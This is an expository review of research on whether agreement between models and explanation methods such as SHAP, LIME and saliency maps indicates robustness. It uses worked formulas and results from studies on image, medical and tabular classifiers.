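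Users can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider checking ten features of a model whose output changes by no more than its input does. They calculate that if a 5 per cent change in the features can alter the output by more than 1 per cent, about 20,000 evaluations would detect this at least 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

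## Does agreement between models show more?

Explanation methods can agree because of how they work, so comparing separately trained models may be a better test. Suppose a neural network and a random forest both rely mainly on blood sugar to predict diabetes. Their agreement alone is not enough to conclude that the pattern lies in the data rather than in the quirks of one model, or that predictions based on it will hold up when the inputs change.

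Agreement between models can show that training gives repeatable results. For example, twenty training runs with different random settings might all produce models with the same leading features, which matters to a hospital that retrains its model every year. But stability and robustness concern how a single trained model responds to altered inputs, and agreement between runs doesn't measure that. If training always returned the fragile classifier B, the runs would agree perfectly.

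The models also lack the independence that Wimsatt's arithmetic requires. They are usually trained on the same records, so a flaw in those records can cause errors in all of them.

### A measure of consistency across training runs

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, argue that consistent explanations across training runs are a "strong surrogate to model robustness". To measure consistency, they train the same kind of model several times, changing only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the rate of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). They then explain each model's predictions on the same test images.

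For each pair of models $a$ and $b$, they train a logistic regression to tell from an explanation alone which model it came from. If the logistic regression has accuracy $M_{(a,b)}$, the separability of the two models is

$$S_{(a,b)} = 2\,\big|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\big|$$

and the consistency over $\alpha$ pairs is one minus the average separability:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} S_{(a,b)}$$

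If the logistic regression can only guess, its accuracy is 0.5 and consistency is 1. If it is always right, consistency is 0.

In one test, Watson and colleagues trained four small image networks on handwritten digits, each from a different seed. The logistic regression told the SHAP explanations of the first two networks apart with an accuracy of 0.973, which gives a separability of 0.946. The average accuracy over all six pairs was about 0.976, so the consistency of the four networks was only about 0.05.

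The full study used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and 77,483 chest X-rays, 47 per cent of which showed oedema, a build-up of fluid. For the digits, the researchers trained several neural networks, two ensembles of networks and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with the widest-margin boundary. For the X-rays, they trained DenseNet-121, a deep image network, and an ensemble of three such networks. The table shows most of the results.

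| Model | Images | Explanation | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Digits | SHAP | 0.944 | 94.1% |
| ADP ensemble | Digits | SHAP | 0.219 | 99.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Digits | SHAP | 0.067 | 98.1% |
| Convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 0.065 | 99.0% |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 0.000 | 99.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.333 | 75.7% |
| DenseNet-121 ensemble | X-rays | SHAP | 0.337 | 80.8% |
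| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.168 | 75.7% |

A consistency of 0.333 means that the logistic regression was right about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent for the SVM. The paper's summary contrasts these two scores, although they come from different tasks. On the digits alone the gap is wider, because no single neural network scored above 0.07. The SVM was also the least accurate model on the digits.

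Watson and colleagues alter inputs only to grade the explanations. They don't attack the models or count how many predictions change under noise. Their infidelity measure compares the change in output that an explanation implies with the change that occurs, and their sensitivity measure tracks how much the explanation itself changes. Consistency correlated weakly with both, at 0.4 and −0.3.

The ADP ensemble would have been a natural test case because it was designed to resist adversarial perturbations. Its consistency is 0.22, higher than that of the ordinary digit networks but far below the SVM's. The study did not attack any of these models, so its results cannot show whether consistency ranks them correctly by robustness.

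Part of the disagreement may be over what "robust" means. Watson and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it is robust to spurious correlations and to irrelevant changes in training. Consistency across training runs is almost by definition robustness in that sense, but it does not measure whether a model is robust to altered inputs.

### Why the support vector machine scored so high

Training a standard SVM means minimising a convex, bowl-shaped function, and essentially one decision function reaches its lowest value. The random seed and the order of the examples may change the path the software takes, but not which solution is optimal. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that models trained on the same data can disagree if the model class is not convex and training is random, and both conditions hold for ordinary neural networks.

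The SVM's high consistency can therefore be explained without assuming that the model is robust. An SVM might still be fairly robust, because its training favours wide margins, but a researcher could check this directly by measuring the distance to the decision boundary.

The single optimum does not fully explain the results, because the SVM's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points across runs, and identical models would have had the same accuracy. Perhaps the software stopped before reaching the optimum, or something else differed between the runs.

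SHAP can also introduce differences between explanations, because it often fills in unknown features from a random sample of background examples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates these differences from those caused by training. It uses one seed for training and another for the background sample, then varies each while holding the other fixed. The same protocol would show how much of the SVM's small inconsistency came from SHAP.

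### What the measure can miss or exaggerate

The logistic regression may detect differences that are too small to matter. Suppose each pixel's attribution varies between images with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the other pixels, and the two models' average attributions differ by $\delta$ for every pixel. With $d$ pixels, the best achievable accuracy is

$$M = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{d}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

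where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function from earlier. Let $\delta$ be a tenth of $\sigma$, which would be hard to see in any one pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the accuracy is $\Phi(1.4)$, or 0.92, and consistency falls to 0.16. With only eleven features, as in the athlete study, the same shift gives an accuracy of 0.57 and a consistency of 0.87.

The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ appears here, as in adversarial attacks, because many tiny differences add up when a classifier can combine them in the right direction. The exact figures would differ for real images, where neighbouring pixels are not independent, but consistency scores for images still cannot be compared with those for patient records.

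The measure can also miss large differences, because it compares two collections of explanations rather than two explanations of the same case. Suppose one model gives age an attribution of +0.3 for half of the patients and −0.3 for the other half, and a second model does the reverse. The logistic regression receives the same mixture from both models, so it can do no better than chance. Consistency is then 1, even though the models give age opposite attributions for every patient.

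Watson and colleagues deliberately chose a sensitive measure, and they give some evidence that the differences matter. In three randomly chosen X-rays, the SHAP maps of two DenseNet-121 models differed in the background and also in the lungs and heart, which are relevant to the diagnosis.

### Why equally accurate models rely on different features

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models can fit the same data equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers now often work with the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's:

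$$\mathcal{R} = \{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

Redundant features are one cause. In the earlier record with two equal columns for a patient's weight, every model of the form $a x_1 + (1 - a)x_2$ makes the same predictions on real patients, so accuracy cannot be used to choose a value of $a$. Real datasets contain features that are nearly redundant, such as the radius, perimeter and area of a tumour.

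Müller, Toborek and colleagues isolated the effect of a network's starting parameters in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023). They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a collection of news texts, always with the same examples in the same order. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. The average distance between these networks' output probabilities was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

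Müller and colleagues compared explanations only for inputs that two networks put in the same class, and still found large differences in the top features in most cases. The size of the differences depended on the measure. For gradient methods on the simpler tabular datasets, distances between the attribution values were smaller and less varied.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied three sources of randomness separately: starting parameters, data order and dropout. They trained 100 networks for each source, holding the other two fixed. Changing the starting parameters often left fewer networks in the Rashomon set, but their predictions differed more. On tabular data, these networks also tended to share the fewest top features. Having more good models therefore does not necessarily mean more disagreement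 in predictions or explanations.

Even logistic regression can show the Rashomon effect if the developer varies a setting. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained 1,000 models on each of ten splits of a breast cancer dataset with 569 patients and 30 features. For each model, she averaged the size of each feature's SHAP values over the test patients, then clustered the resulting lists to see whether they formed separate groups.

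With a fixed regularisation strength, which controls how heavily training penalises large weights, the explanations formed a single group in every split. The single-optimum account predicts this, since training a regularised logistic regression is also a convex problem. When the strength ranged from 0.01 to 100, the explanations formed two groups in every split, and the models in the two groups were almost equally accurate.

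Bensmail also reports that models with nearly the same regularisation strength can fall into different groups, and takes this as evidence of distinct mechanisms. This is hard to reconcile with her use of a deterministic solver, since the same data and setting should give the same model, and a slightly different setting should give a slightly different one. A clustering algorithm can also split one continuous curve into two groups. It seems safer to conclude only that a range of reasonable settings allows noticeably different explanations at similar accuracy.

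The differences could matter to individual patients. For 76 test patients in one split, typical models from the two groups gave probabilities of cancer that differed by more than 0.1. For one malignant tumour, the probabilities were 0.72 and 0.04. The explanations for random forests also fell into two regions, but the forests' predictions often differed little. Disagreement between explanations is therefore weak evidence of disagreement between predictions, even when the inputs are unaltered.

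### What keeps explanations the same after retraining

In 2023, Meyer, Ley and colleagues, in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, worked out conditions under which explanations change little when a developer retrains a model on slightly different data. Their argument has two steps. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the model's parameters before and after retraining. Up to a small constant, the distance between them satisfies

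$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}}$$

where $d(D_1, D_2)$ is the distance between the old and new data, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, and $L$ limits how fast the first model responds to changes in its inputs. The average change in the gradient explanations is then at most this distance multiplied by another constant, which is smaller for networks with smaller weights and smoother units.

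$L$ links explanations to robustness, because a small $L$ means that the output changes slowly as the input changes. If the other terms are fixed, a smaller $L$ for the first model gives a smaller upper bound on how far its explanations can move. But consistent explanations do not show that $L$ is small, because strong weight decay or a small change in the data can also keep explanations the same. Meyer and colleagues point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

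Their experiments show that weight decay, a training setting, can greatly reduce how much a model's gradients change after retraining. They trained networks on life-expectancy data from before 2012, then retrained them from scratch with the later years added. The average difference between the old and new gradients was 0.295 without weight decay and 0.003 with weight decay of 0.01.

Some of that drop may come from smaller gradients overall. Dividing a linear model's weights and constant term by ten divides the differences between gradients by ten, but it doesn't move the decision boundary, so robustness stays the same. Smaller gradients cannot be the full explanation, though, because weight decay also improved agreement on the top five features, which does not depend on the size of the gradients.

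Restricting what a model can learn has a similar effect. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert studied a French language model that classifies news articles as information or opinion. They trained it with 200 seeds, kept 100 versions whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and compared explanations on texts that all 100 classified the same way.

They did this once with all the model's weights trainable and once with only the final classification part trainable. For one 51-word text, they looked at the seven most relevant words in each explanation. The 100 explanations drew on only ten different words when just the final part was trainable, and on most of the text when all the weights were. Bogaert and colleagues expected the restricted version to be more consistent because training changes far fewer of its weights, but that is no reason to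 think its predictions withstand noise or attack.

### Models that share a shortcut

Models can also agree because they have all learned the same shortcut. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in models that detect disease from recordings of chickens. Farm recordings contain steady background sounds, such as ventilation. If one of these sounds is more common in recordings of sick birds, several models may learn to use it. Their explanations would then agree, which would make the sound look like a reliable sign of disease.

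The researchers designed a test for agreement on constant noise. They turn each recording into a grid of times and frequencies and apply Integrated Gradients to four different neural networks. For each network they mark the most important cells, then count the cells that several networks share. Next, they shift each network's marks by a different random amount of time, wrapping around at the end of the recording, and count again. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the false discovery rate:

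$$\text{FDR} = \frac{\text{average number of shared cells after shifting} + 1}{\text{number of shared cells before shifting} + 1}$$

A constant hum occupies the same frequencies throughout the recording, so shifting the marks makes no difference and the ratio is 1. A cough is brief, so shifting separates the networks' marks. If a cough lasts for a fraction $\rho$ of the recording and all $K$ networks mark it, the probability that their marks coincide at a given moment is $\rho$ before random shifting and $\rho^K$ after it. The ratio is therefore about $\rho^{K-1}$, or about 0.0001 for four networks and a cough that fills 5 per cent of the recording.

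Madabushi and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which they had added high-frequency noise to every recording of an unhealthy bird. All four networks were 94 to 99 per cent accurate. The test flagged 81 of the 121 recordings with added noise (67 per cent) and 19 of the 139 healthy recordings (14 per cent).

The explanations in the flagged unhealthy recordings were also faithful. Hiding the shared cells lowered the networks' confidence by between 0.45 and 0.85 on average. So four accurate networks agreed, and their explanations correctly identified what they were using, but it had nothing to do with disease. A fan switching off might be enough to change their predictions.

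The permutation test catches only one kind of shortcut. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that brief noises at a fixed moment, such as a click from a sensor, would pass as genuine signs. A real symptom that lasted for the whole recording, such as laboured breathing, would presumably fail. The test also has no obvious equivalent for ordinary patient records, which have no time axis to shift.

### Attacks that work on several models

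If two models respond to the same features in the same way, an attack on one may also work on the other. Researchers call this transfer, and it is a practical risk because an attacker can prepare a perturbation on their own model without access to the target.

For linear models, the effect of gradient agreement is easy to calculate. Suppose an attacker builds a perturbation against model $a$, pointing along its weight vector, and uses it on model $b$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors, only the part of the perturbation that lies along $b$'s weights affects $b$'s score. Instead of $b$'s own adversarial distance $\Delta_b(x)$, the attacker needs a change of length

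$$r = \frac{\Delta_b(x)}{\cos\theta}$$

If the gradients match exactly, the borrowed attack is as efficient as one made for $b$. If the cosine between them is 0.9, the perturbation has to be only 11 per cent longer. For two unrelated models with 10,000 features, the cosine is typically about 0.01, so the perturbation has to be about 100 times longer, and the attacker does little better than with random noise.

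*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found the same pattern in classifiers of handwritten digits. When two models' input gradients had higher cosine similarity, the perturbations that fooled them were also more alike. The paper cautions that gradient alignment is only a relative measure, because transfer also depends on how large the target model's gradients are. Agreement between plain gradient explanations thus shows that two models are likely to share weaknesses, but not how small a perturbation would exploit them. If a hospital uses two models with similar gradients to check each other, the second adds little protection against adversarial attacks.

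*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured the similarity of 69 image architectures by how well attacks transferred between them. Changing a network's starting parameters or training settings altered the similarity less than changing its architecture. This seems to conflict with the near-zero consistency that Watson and colleagues found for retrained digit networks. The studies used different images and models, but one possible reason is that a logistic regression can easily detect differences between explanations that matter little to an attacker.

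### Evidence in favour of the inference

Robust training can make models more alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared networks by testing whether image changes that don't affect one network also don't affect another. Networks with similar architectures had much in common after ordinary training on small colour images. Adversarial training made even networks with different architectures highly similar.

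By the earlier Bayesian reasoning, similarity between models could therefore raise the probability that they are robust. But the study compared the networks' internal representations, not their feature attributions. Convex training, strong weight decay and shared shortcuts also make models agree, so the increase could be small.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, come closer to testing the link on tabular data similar to patient records. On each of five datasets, they trained a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case from the most similar training examples. They then made 100 slightly altered copies of each test case, designed to resemble real data.

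"Agreement" here means that all three models predict the same class. The three models' explanations are averaged into one, without measuring how similar they are. Explanation stability is measured as the rank correlation between the explanation of a case and the explanations of its altered copies, leaving out any copy for which a model's prediction changed.

They measure the link between agreement and explanation stability with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case on which the models agree has a more stable explanation than a randomly chosen case on which they disagree. An AUC of 0.5 means no link. The AUC column below is for the averaged explanation. The "copies kept" columns give the average share of altered copies for which all three models kept their original predictions.

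| Dataset | Cases with disagreement | Copies kept, models agree | Copies kept, models disagree | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 198 of 1,000 | 78% | 76% | 0.59 |
| Bank marketing | 71 of 1,000 | 91% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Home-equity credit | 142 of 500 | 68% | 66% | 0.61 |
| Cancer | 4 of 50 | 90% | 20% | 0.92 |
| White wine | 24 of 200 | 82% | 49% | 0.50 |

The link between model agreement and explanation stability is weak. The highest AUC rests on only four cases of disagreement. The AUC for the neural network's explanations on the wine data was 0.05, so explanations were nearly always more stable where the models disagreed.

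The "copies kept" columns are more encouraging because they measure the stability of predictions directly. On three of the five datasets, predictions stayed the same after small random changes much more often when the models agreed. This is probably because models tend to disagree about cases near a decision boundary, where a small change can alter the prediction. Vascotto and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, so their results are not evidence about robustness. But disagreement between the models' predictions was a useful sign of instability on some datasets, and researchers can check for it without computing any explanations.

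## How stable are the explanations themselves?

Explanation methods, like measuring instruments, have error. If two nearly identical inputs get different explanations, the model may behave differently at the two inputs, or the explanation method may have introduced a difference. A researcher who compares explanations across methods or models needs to know how large this error is.

### Four possible results

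When a researcher changes an input slightly, the prediction and the explanation can each stay the same or change. Every combination has more than one possible interpretation.

| | Explanation stays similar | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction stays the same** | The model behaves alike at both inputs, or the method is insensitive to the model | The model responds to its features differently at the new input, or the method has added error |
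| **Prediction changes** | The score has crossed the threshold while each feature kept its influence, or the method has missed a real change | The model relies on different features for the new prediction, or the method is now explaining a different label |

If a model is linear, its prediction can change while its gradient explanation stays the same, as with classifier A. An attacker can also cause this deliberately. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues describe another group's attack on medical images that changed the classification but left the explanation looking the same (*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*).

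When a model's prediction and its explanation both change, part of the change in the explanation may be trivial, because software often explains whichever label the model predicts. In a linear model with two labels, a switch from "diabetic" to "not diabetic" reverses the sign of every attribution, even though the model treats the features as it did before.

Researchers have paid most attention to explanations that change while the prediction does not. Many treat this as a fault in the explanation method, but it can be an accurate report. Suppose a model predicts disease from two blood markers, each scaled from 0 to 1, and its score is the larger of the two:

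$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

Suppose a model's score is the larger of two markers. A patient's markers are 0.80 and 0.79, and a repeat test gives 0.79 and 0.80. The score is 0.80 both times, well above a threshold of 0.5. But a small change in the score can only come from the first marker in the first test and the second marker in the repeat, so the plain gradient correctly moves all the credit from one marker to the other.

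In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue that explanations can be unstable because of the method, the model or the user's idea of which inputs are similar. They point out that a very local explanation should be less stable than a broad one, so some users may want the instability.

### Measures of explanation stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how far an explanation moves relative to the input. If $E(x)$ is the explanation at $x$, they look for the largest ratio within a distance $\epsilon$:

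$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x) - E(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

A high value means low explanation stability. For categorical records, where tiny changes make no sense, the comparison includes only real cases from the dataset within $\epsilon$ of each case.

The table applies this ratio to the two blood tests. The SmoothGrad row uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

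| Method | First test | Second test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.8 | 80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 | 5.6 |
| SHAP, zero baseline | 0.405, 0.395 | 0.395, 0.405 | 1 |

The ratios range from 1 to 100 across the four methods, for the same model and the same pair of inputs. But the top feature changes with every method, so a measure based on that feature would rate the methods equally unstable.

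An explanation's stability also depends on the user's settings. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on how much explanations from SmoothGrad and a version of LIME can change relative to a change in the input. The limit is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise these methods add to the input. A user can therefore make the explanations more stable by increasing the noise, without changing the model.

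Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove for several explanation methods, including SHAP, that if a model's output is likely to change gradually between nearby inputs, its explanations for those inputs are likely to be similar. Similar explanations do not imply that the output changes gradually, because a method that returned the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable on any model.

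Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio describes the worst nearby input, much as robustness does for predictions. An average over random changes is closer to stability. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, compute such an average for tabular data, scored from 0 to 1 so users can compare methods and datasets. They generate altered cases that resemble real ones, because explanations tend to vary more on unrealistic inputs.

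They also left LIME and SHAP out of their experiments because earlier work had found both unstable. LIME's random variation between runs can badly distort the ratio. If LIME's explanations of the same patient typically differ by 0.05 between runs, two patients who are 0.001 apart will have a ratio of about 50 even if the model treats them identically. It makes sense to run a random method several times on one input before testing it on altered ones.

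### Early experiments with altered inputs

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods on tabular data and images. On an artificial dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a neural network.

In one experiment, adding Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit barely changed the network's confidence but did change the explanations, especially those from LIME and Occlusion. In another, researchers searched for a small alteration to a photograph of a dog that would change the saliency map as much as possible. The alteration lowered the probability of the correct breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two maps were strikingly different.

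LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than the gradient-based methods. The search allowed only 40 trials for each of them, compared with 200 for the others, so it could easily have missed their worst cases. On the other hand, some of LIME's apparent instability may come from its random sampling.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether an explanation should be stable if the model is not, and answered that it depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for bugs may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one image but not the next. Someone trying to learn about a disease needs the features that the model uses consistently, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that explanations for this purpose may have to be even more stable than the model.

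In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, final version 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou ran a larger test. They used plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to explain a network's predictions for 512 photographs it had classified correctly. Then they altered the photographs without changing any predicted label.

Even random changes to an image had a large effect on the explanations. When every pixel value was randomly moved up or down by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average, for all three methods. Deliberately chosen changes of the same size altered the explanations much more. One moved the highlighted area from a lorry to the cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to disrupt.

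The 30 per cent figure overstates how different the maps would look to a viewer after random changes. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from the network's input of about 50,000 would share only about 2 per cent. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes affected the ranking of individual pixels but did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps.

Their explanation for the effect is curvature. If $S$ is the model's score and $\delta$ is a small change to the input, the gradient changes by approximately

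$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score. In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient never changes. In a deep network with many inputs, small changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient.

Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with $S = g(w \cdot x)$, a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function $g$. But perturbing the input multiplies every entry of this model's gradient by the same factor. Since they rescale each map so that its entries sum to 1, the rescaled map would not change. The relative importance of features can change only in a model that combines several such units or, like the two-marker model, switches between features.

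Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between explanations to the network, not to a fault in the explanation methods. A saliency map describes how sensitive the network is at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the input is changed. This argument is convincing for plain gradients, which have an exact definition and no random component. It is less convincing for a method like LIME, where part of the difference comes from sampling.

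An accurate but unstable explanation can still mislead. A doctor who uses a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy needs to know whether the map would highlight a different spot if the scan were slightly different.

### Explanations that depend on the units

The input can also change in a way that makes no difference to the model's output. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, adjusting its constant terms to compensate. If a unit in the first network computes $w \cdot x + b$ and the inputs shift by $m$, the new constant is $b - w \cdot m$. The two networks gave identical outputs for corresponding images, and both were 98.3 per cent accurate.

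The two networks also had identical gradients, but Gradient × Input produced different maps for them. Integrated Gradients did too when its baseline was zero. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks because the baseline shifted along with the data. But when the researchers added a chequered pattern to all the images and adjusted the network again, the pattern appeared in the explanations with every Integrated Gradients baseline they tried.

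A change of units has the same effect on patient records. Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to a risk score for each degree of body temperature, and a patient's temperature is 38 °C. Gradient × Input gives temperature an attribution of $0.02 \times 38 = 0.76$. If the hospital records temperature in kelvins and adjusts the constant term, the attribution becomes $0.02 \times 311.15 = 6.22$. Temperature could move from the bottom of the ranking to the top, though no patient's prediction changes. With a normal body temperature of 37 °C as the baseline, the attribution is 0.02 in either unit.

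Kindermans and colleagues call methods that change in this way unreliable. A more charitable reading is that the two attributions are relative to different baselines, since a zero baseline is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second. Each attribution is correct for its own baseline, but a user who doesn't know which one the software used could easily misread them.

### Explanations that ignore what the model has learned

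In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for explanations that stay the same when they should change. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing the network had learned remained. A method that describes the trained model should give a very different saliency map by the end.

Plain gradients passed this test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions of an image. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed, as did its combination with GradCAM, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

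In a medical example, the researchers applied Guided Backpropagation to a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and then to the same network with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

A second test used networks trained on images of digits with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits, while plain gradients changed substantially.

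The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input depended on the measure. As the researchers randomised the network, the maps stayed similar to the originals, both visually and by a rank correlation that ignored signs. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input, at least when the baseline is zero. A black background pixel with value 0 therefore gets an attribution of 0 whatever the gradient is, and the outline of the digit stays visible for any network.

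Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. They show that even a one-layer network with random weights can produce maps that trace edges, because its gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and different units are active at an edge.

Agreement among explanation methods that highlight edges in the input is no evidence of what a network has learned. These methods would also score very well on explanation stability, because small input changes leave most edges where they were. Randomising the network's weights is an easy way to expose the problem, and also a way to apply Schuster and Boge's requirement that explanations should differ when the models do.

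### Repeated runs of SHAP

The 2026 study *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures SHAP's own error more directly. It applies the two-seed protocol described earlier, varying either the training or SHAP's background sample for the same patient or loan applicant. Each background sample contains 100 examples, and five runs per case give ten pairs of explanations to compare.

In one example, a network refuses an applicant a loan, and two runs of SHAP on that same prediction have none of their highest-ranked features in common. The first run ranks the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest. The second ranks savings, the state of the current account and credit history highest.

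Training caused more of the variation on the two small datasets, with some exceptions, and SHAP caused more on the two large ones. A likely reason is that a model trained on a few hundred records depends more on chance. SHAP also randomly selects which combinations of features to evaluate, and the seed did not fully control this selection, so some of SHAP's variation may come from it rather than from the background sample.

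The results depended heavily on the choice of measure. The study compares each pair of explanations with a threshold from a simulation of random variation. For a transformer network designed for tabular data, the table shows how often pairs exceeded that threshold.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Distance between attributions above threshold | Difference in top three features above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
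| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 0% | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 0% | 28% |
| Income | 45,960 | 8 | 0% | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 0% | 49% |

SHAP would seem stable if only distances were considered, but up to half of the comparisons showed substantial changes in the top three features. When several features have almost equal attributions, a tiny change can reorder them. In the two-marker model, a shift of 0.01 changed which marker ranked first. The contrast in the table depends partly on the thresholds, which come from two different simulations. A lower distance threshold would have flagged more pairs.

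Some of these changes involve only the third and fourth features, which may not matter much. But on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, the top-ranked feature differed in 43 per cent of comparisons. It was far more stable on Diabetes and German Credit, where the same feature ranked first about 96 per cent of the time.

Replacing the random background sample with a small set of cluster centres (the K-Means option) reduces the variation. Repeated runs then agree much more closely, but the answer they agree on can differ from the explanation based on the full dataset. For a decision tree trained on the borrower data, 89 per cent of the K-Means explanations differed from the full-dataset explanation by more than the top-three threshold, compared with 6 per cent of those using random samples. According to the study, this is not strictly an error, because cluster centres define a different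 quantity. For a user who wants the explanation based on the full dataset, though, K-Means introduces a consistent bias.

A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation either. Explanations were usually more stable when the predicted probability was above 0.9 or below 0.1 than when it was near 0.5, but on the borrower data the pattern reversed for several types of model.

If two runs of SHAP can differ in their top three features, a match or mismatch between LIME and a single SHAP run in the clinical comparisons could be due to chance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends reporting the spread over several runs.

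### Accidental and deliberate changes to medical images

Repetto and colleagues compared how ordinary image faults and deliberate manipulation affect explanations. They used skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans, with eight neural networks and ten explanation methods. The ordinary faults were reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. The deliberate manipulation changed each pixel's value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255 and had to leave the predicted label unchanged.

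The table gives results on the skin photographs for one network, ResNet50, which was 91 per cent accurate on undisturbed images. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. The similarity score, SSIM, compares the structure, brightness and contrast of two maps, and identical maps score 1.

| Disturbance | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++, similarity | Grad-CAM++, distance | SmoothGrad, similarity | SmoothGrad, distance |
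|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate change | 91% | 0.53 | 50.1 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| Reduced contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 9.3 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 25.9 | 0.61 | 9.6 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.78 | 25.3 | 0.61 | 9.6 |

Grad-CAM++ explanations changed little under reduced contrast but a lot under deliberate manipulation. An explanation method, like a classifier, can thus be stable under noise and still be easy to attack. Testing it with noise alone would give a misleading impression of how well it resists attacks.

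Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most stable method for this type of network. But its scores hardly differ between a mild loss of contrast and a deliberate attack, and the other three networks of this type show much the same pattern. SmoothGrad adds random noise each time it runs, so much of the difference between its maps before and after a disturbance may be sampling error. Running it twice on the same undisturbed image would show how much. If those two maps had a similarity of about 0.62, the disturbances would have added almost nothing to the difference.

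The accuracy column shows a drop of 14 to 18 percentage points under compression and speckle noise, so the model gave different answers for many images. Some of the changes in the explanations probably reflect those new answers. Reduced contrast is a better test of the explanations because accuracy barely changed, although some individual predictions may still have changed.

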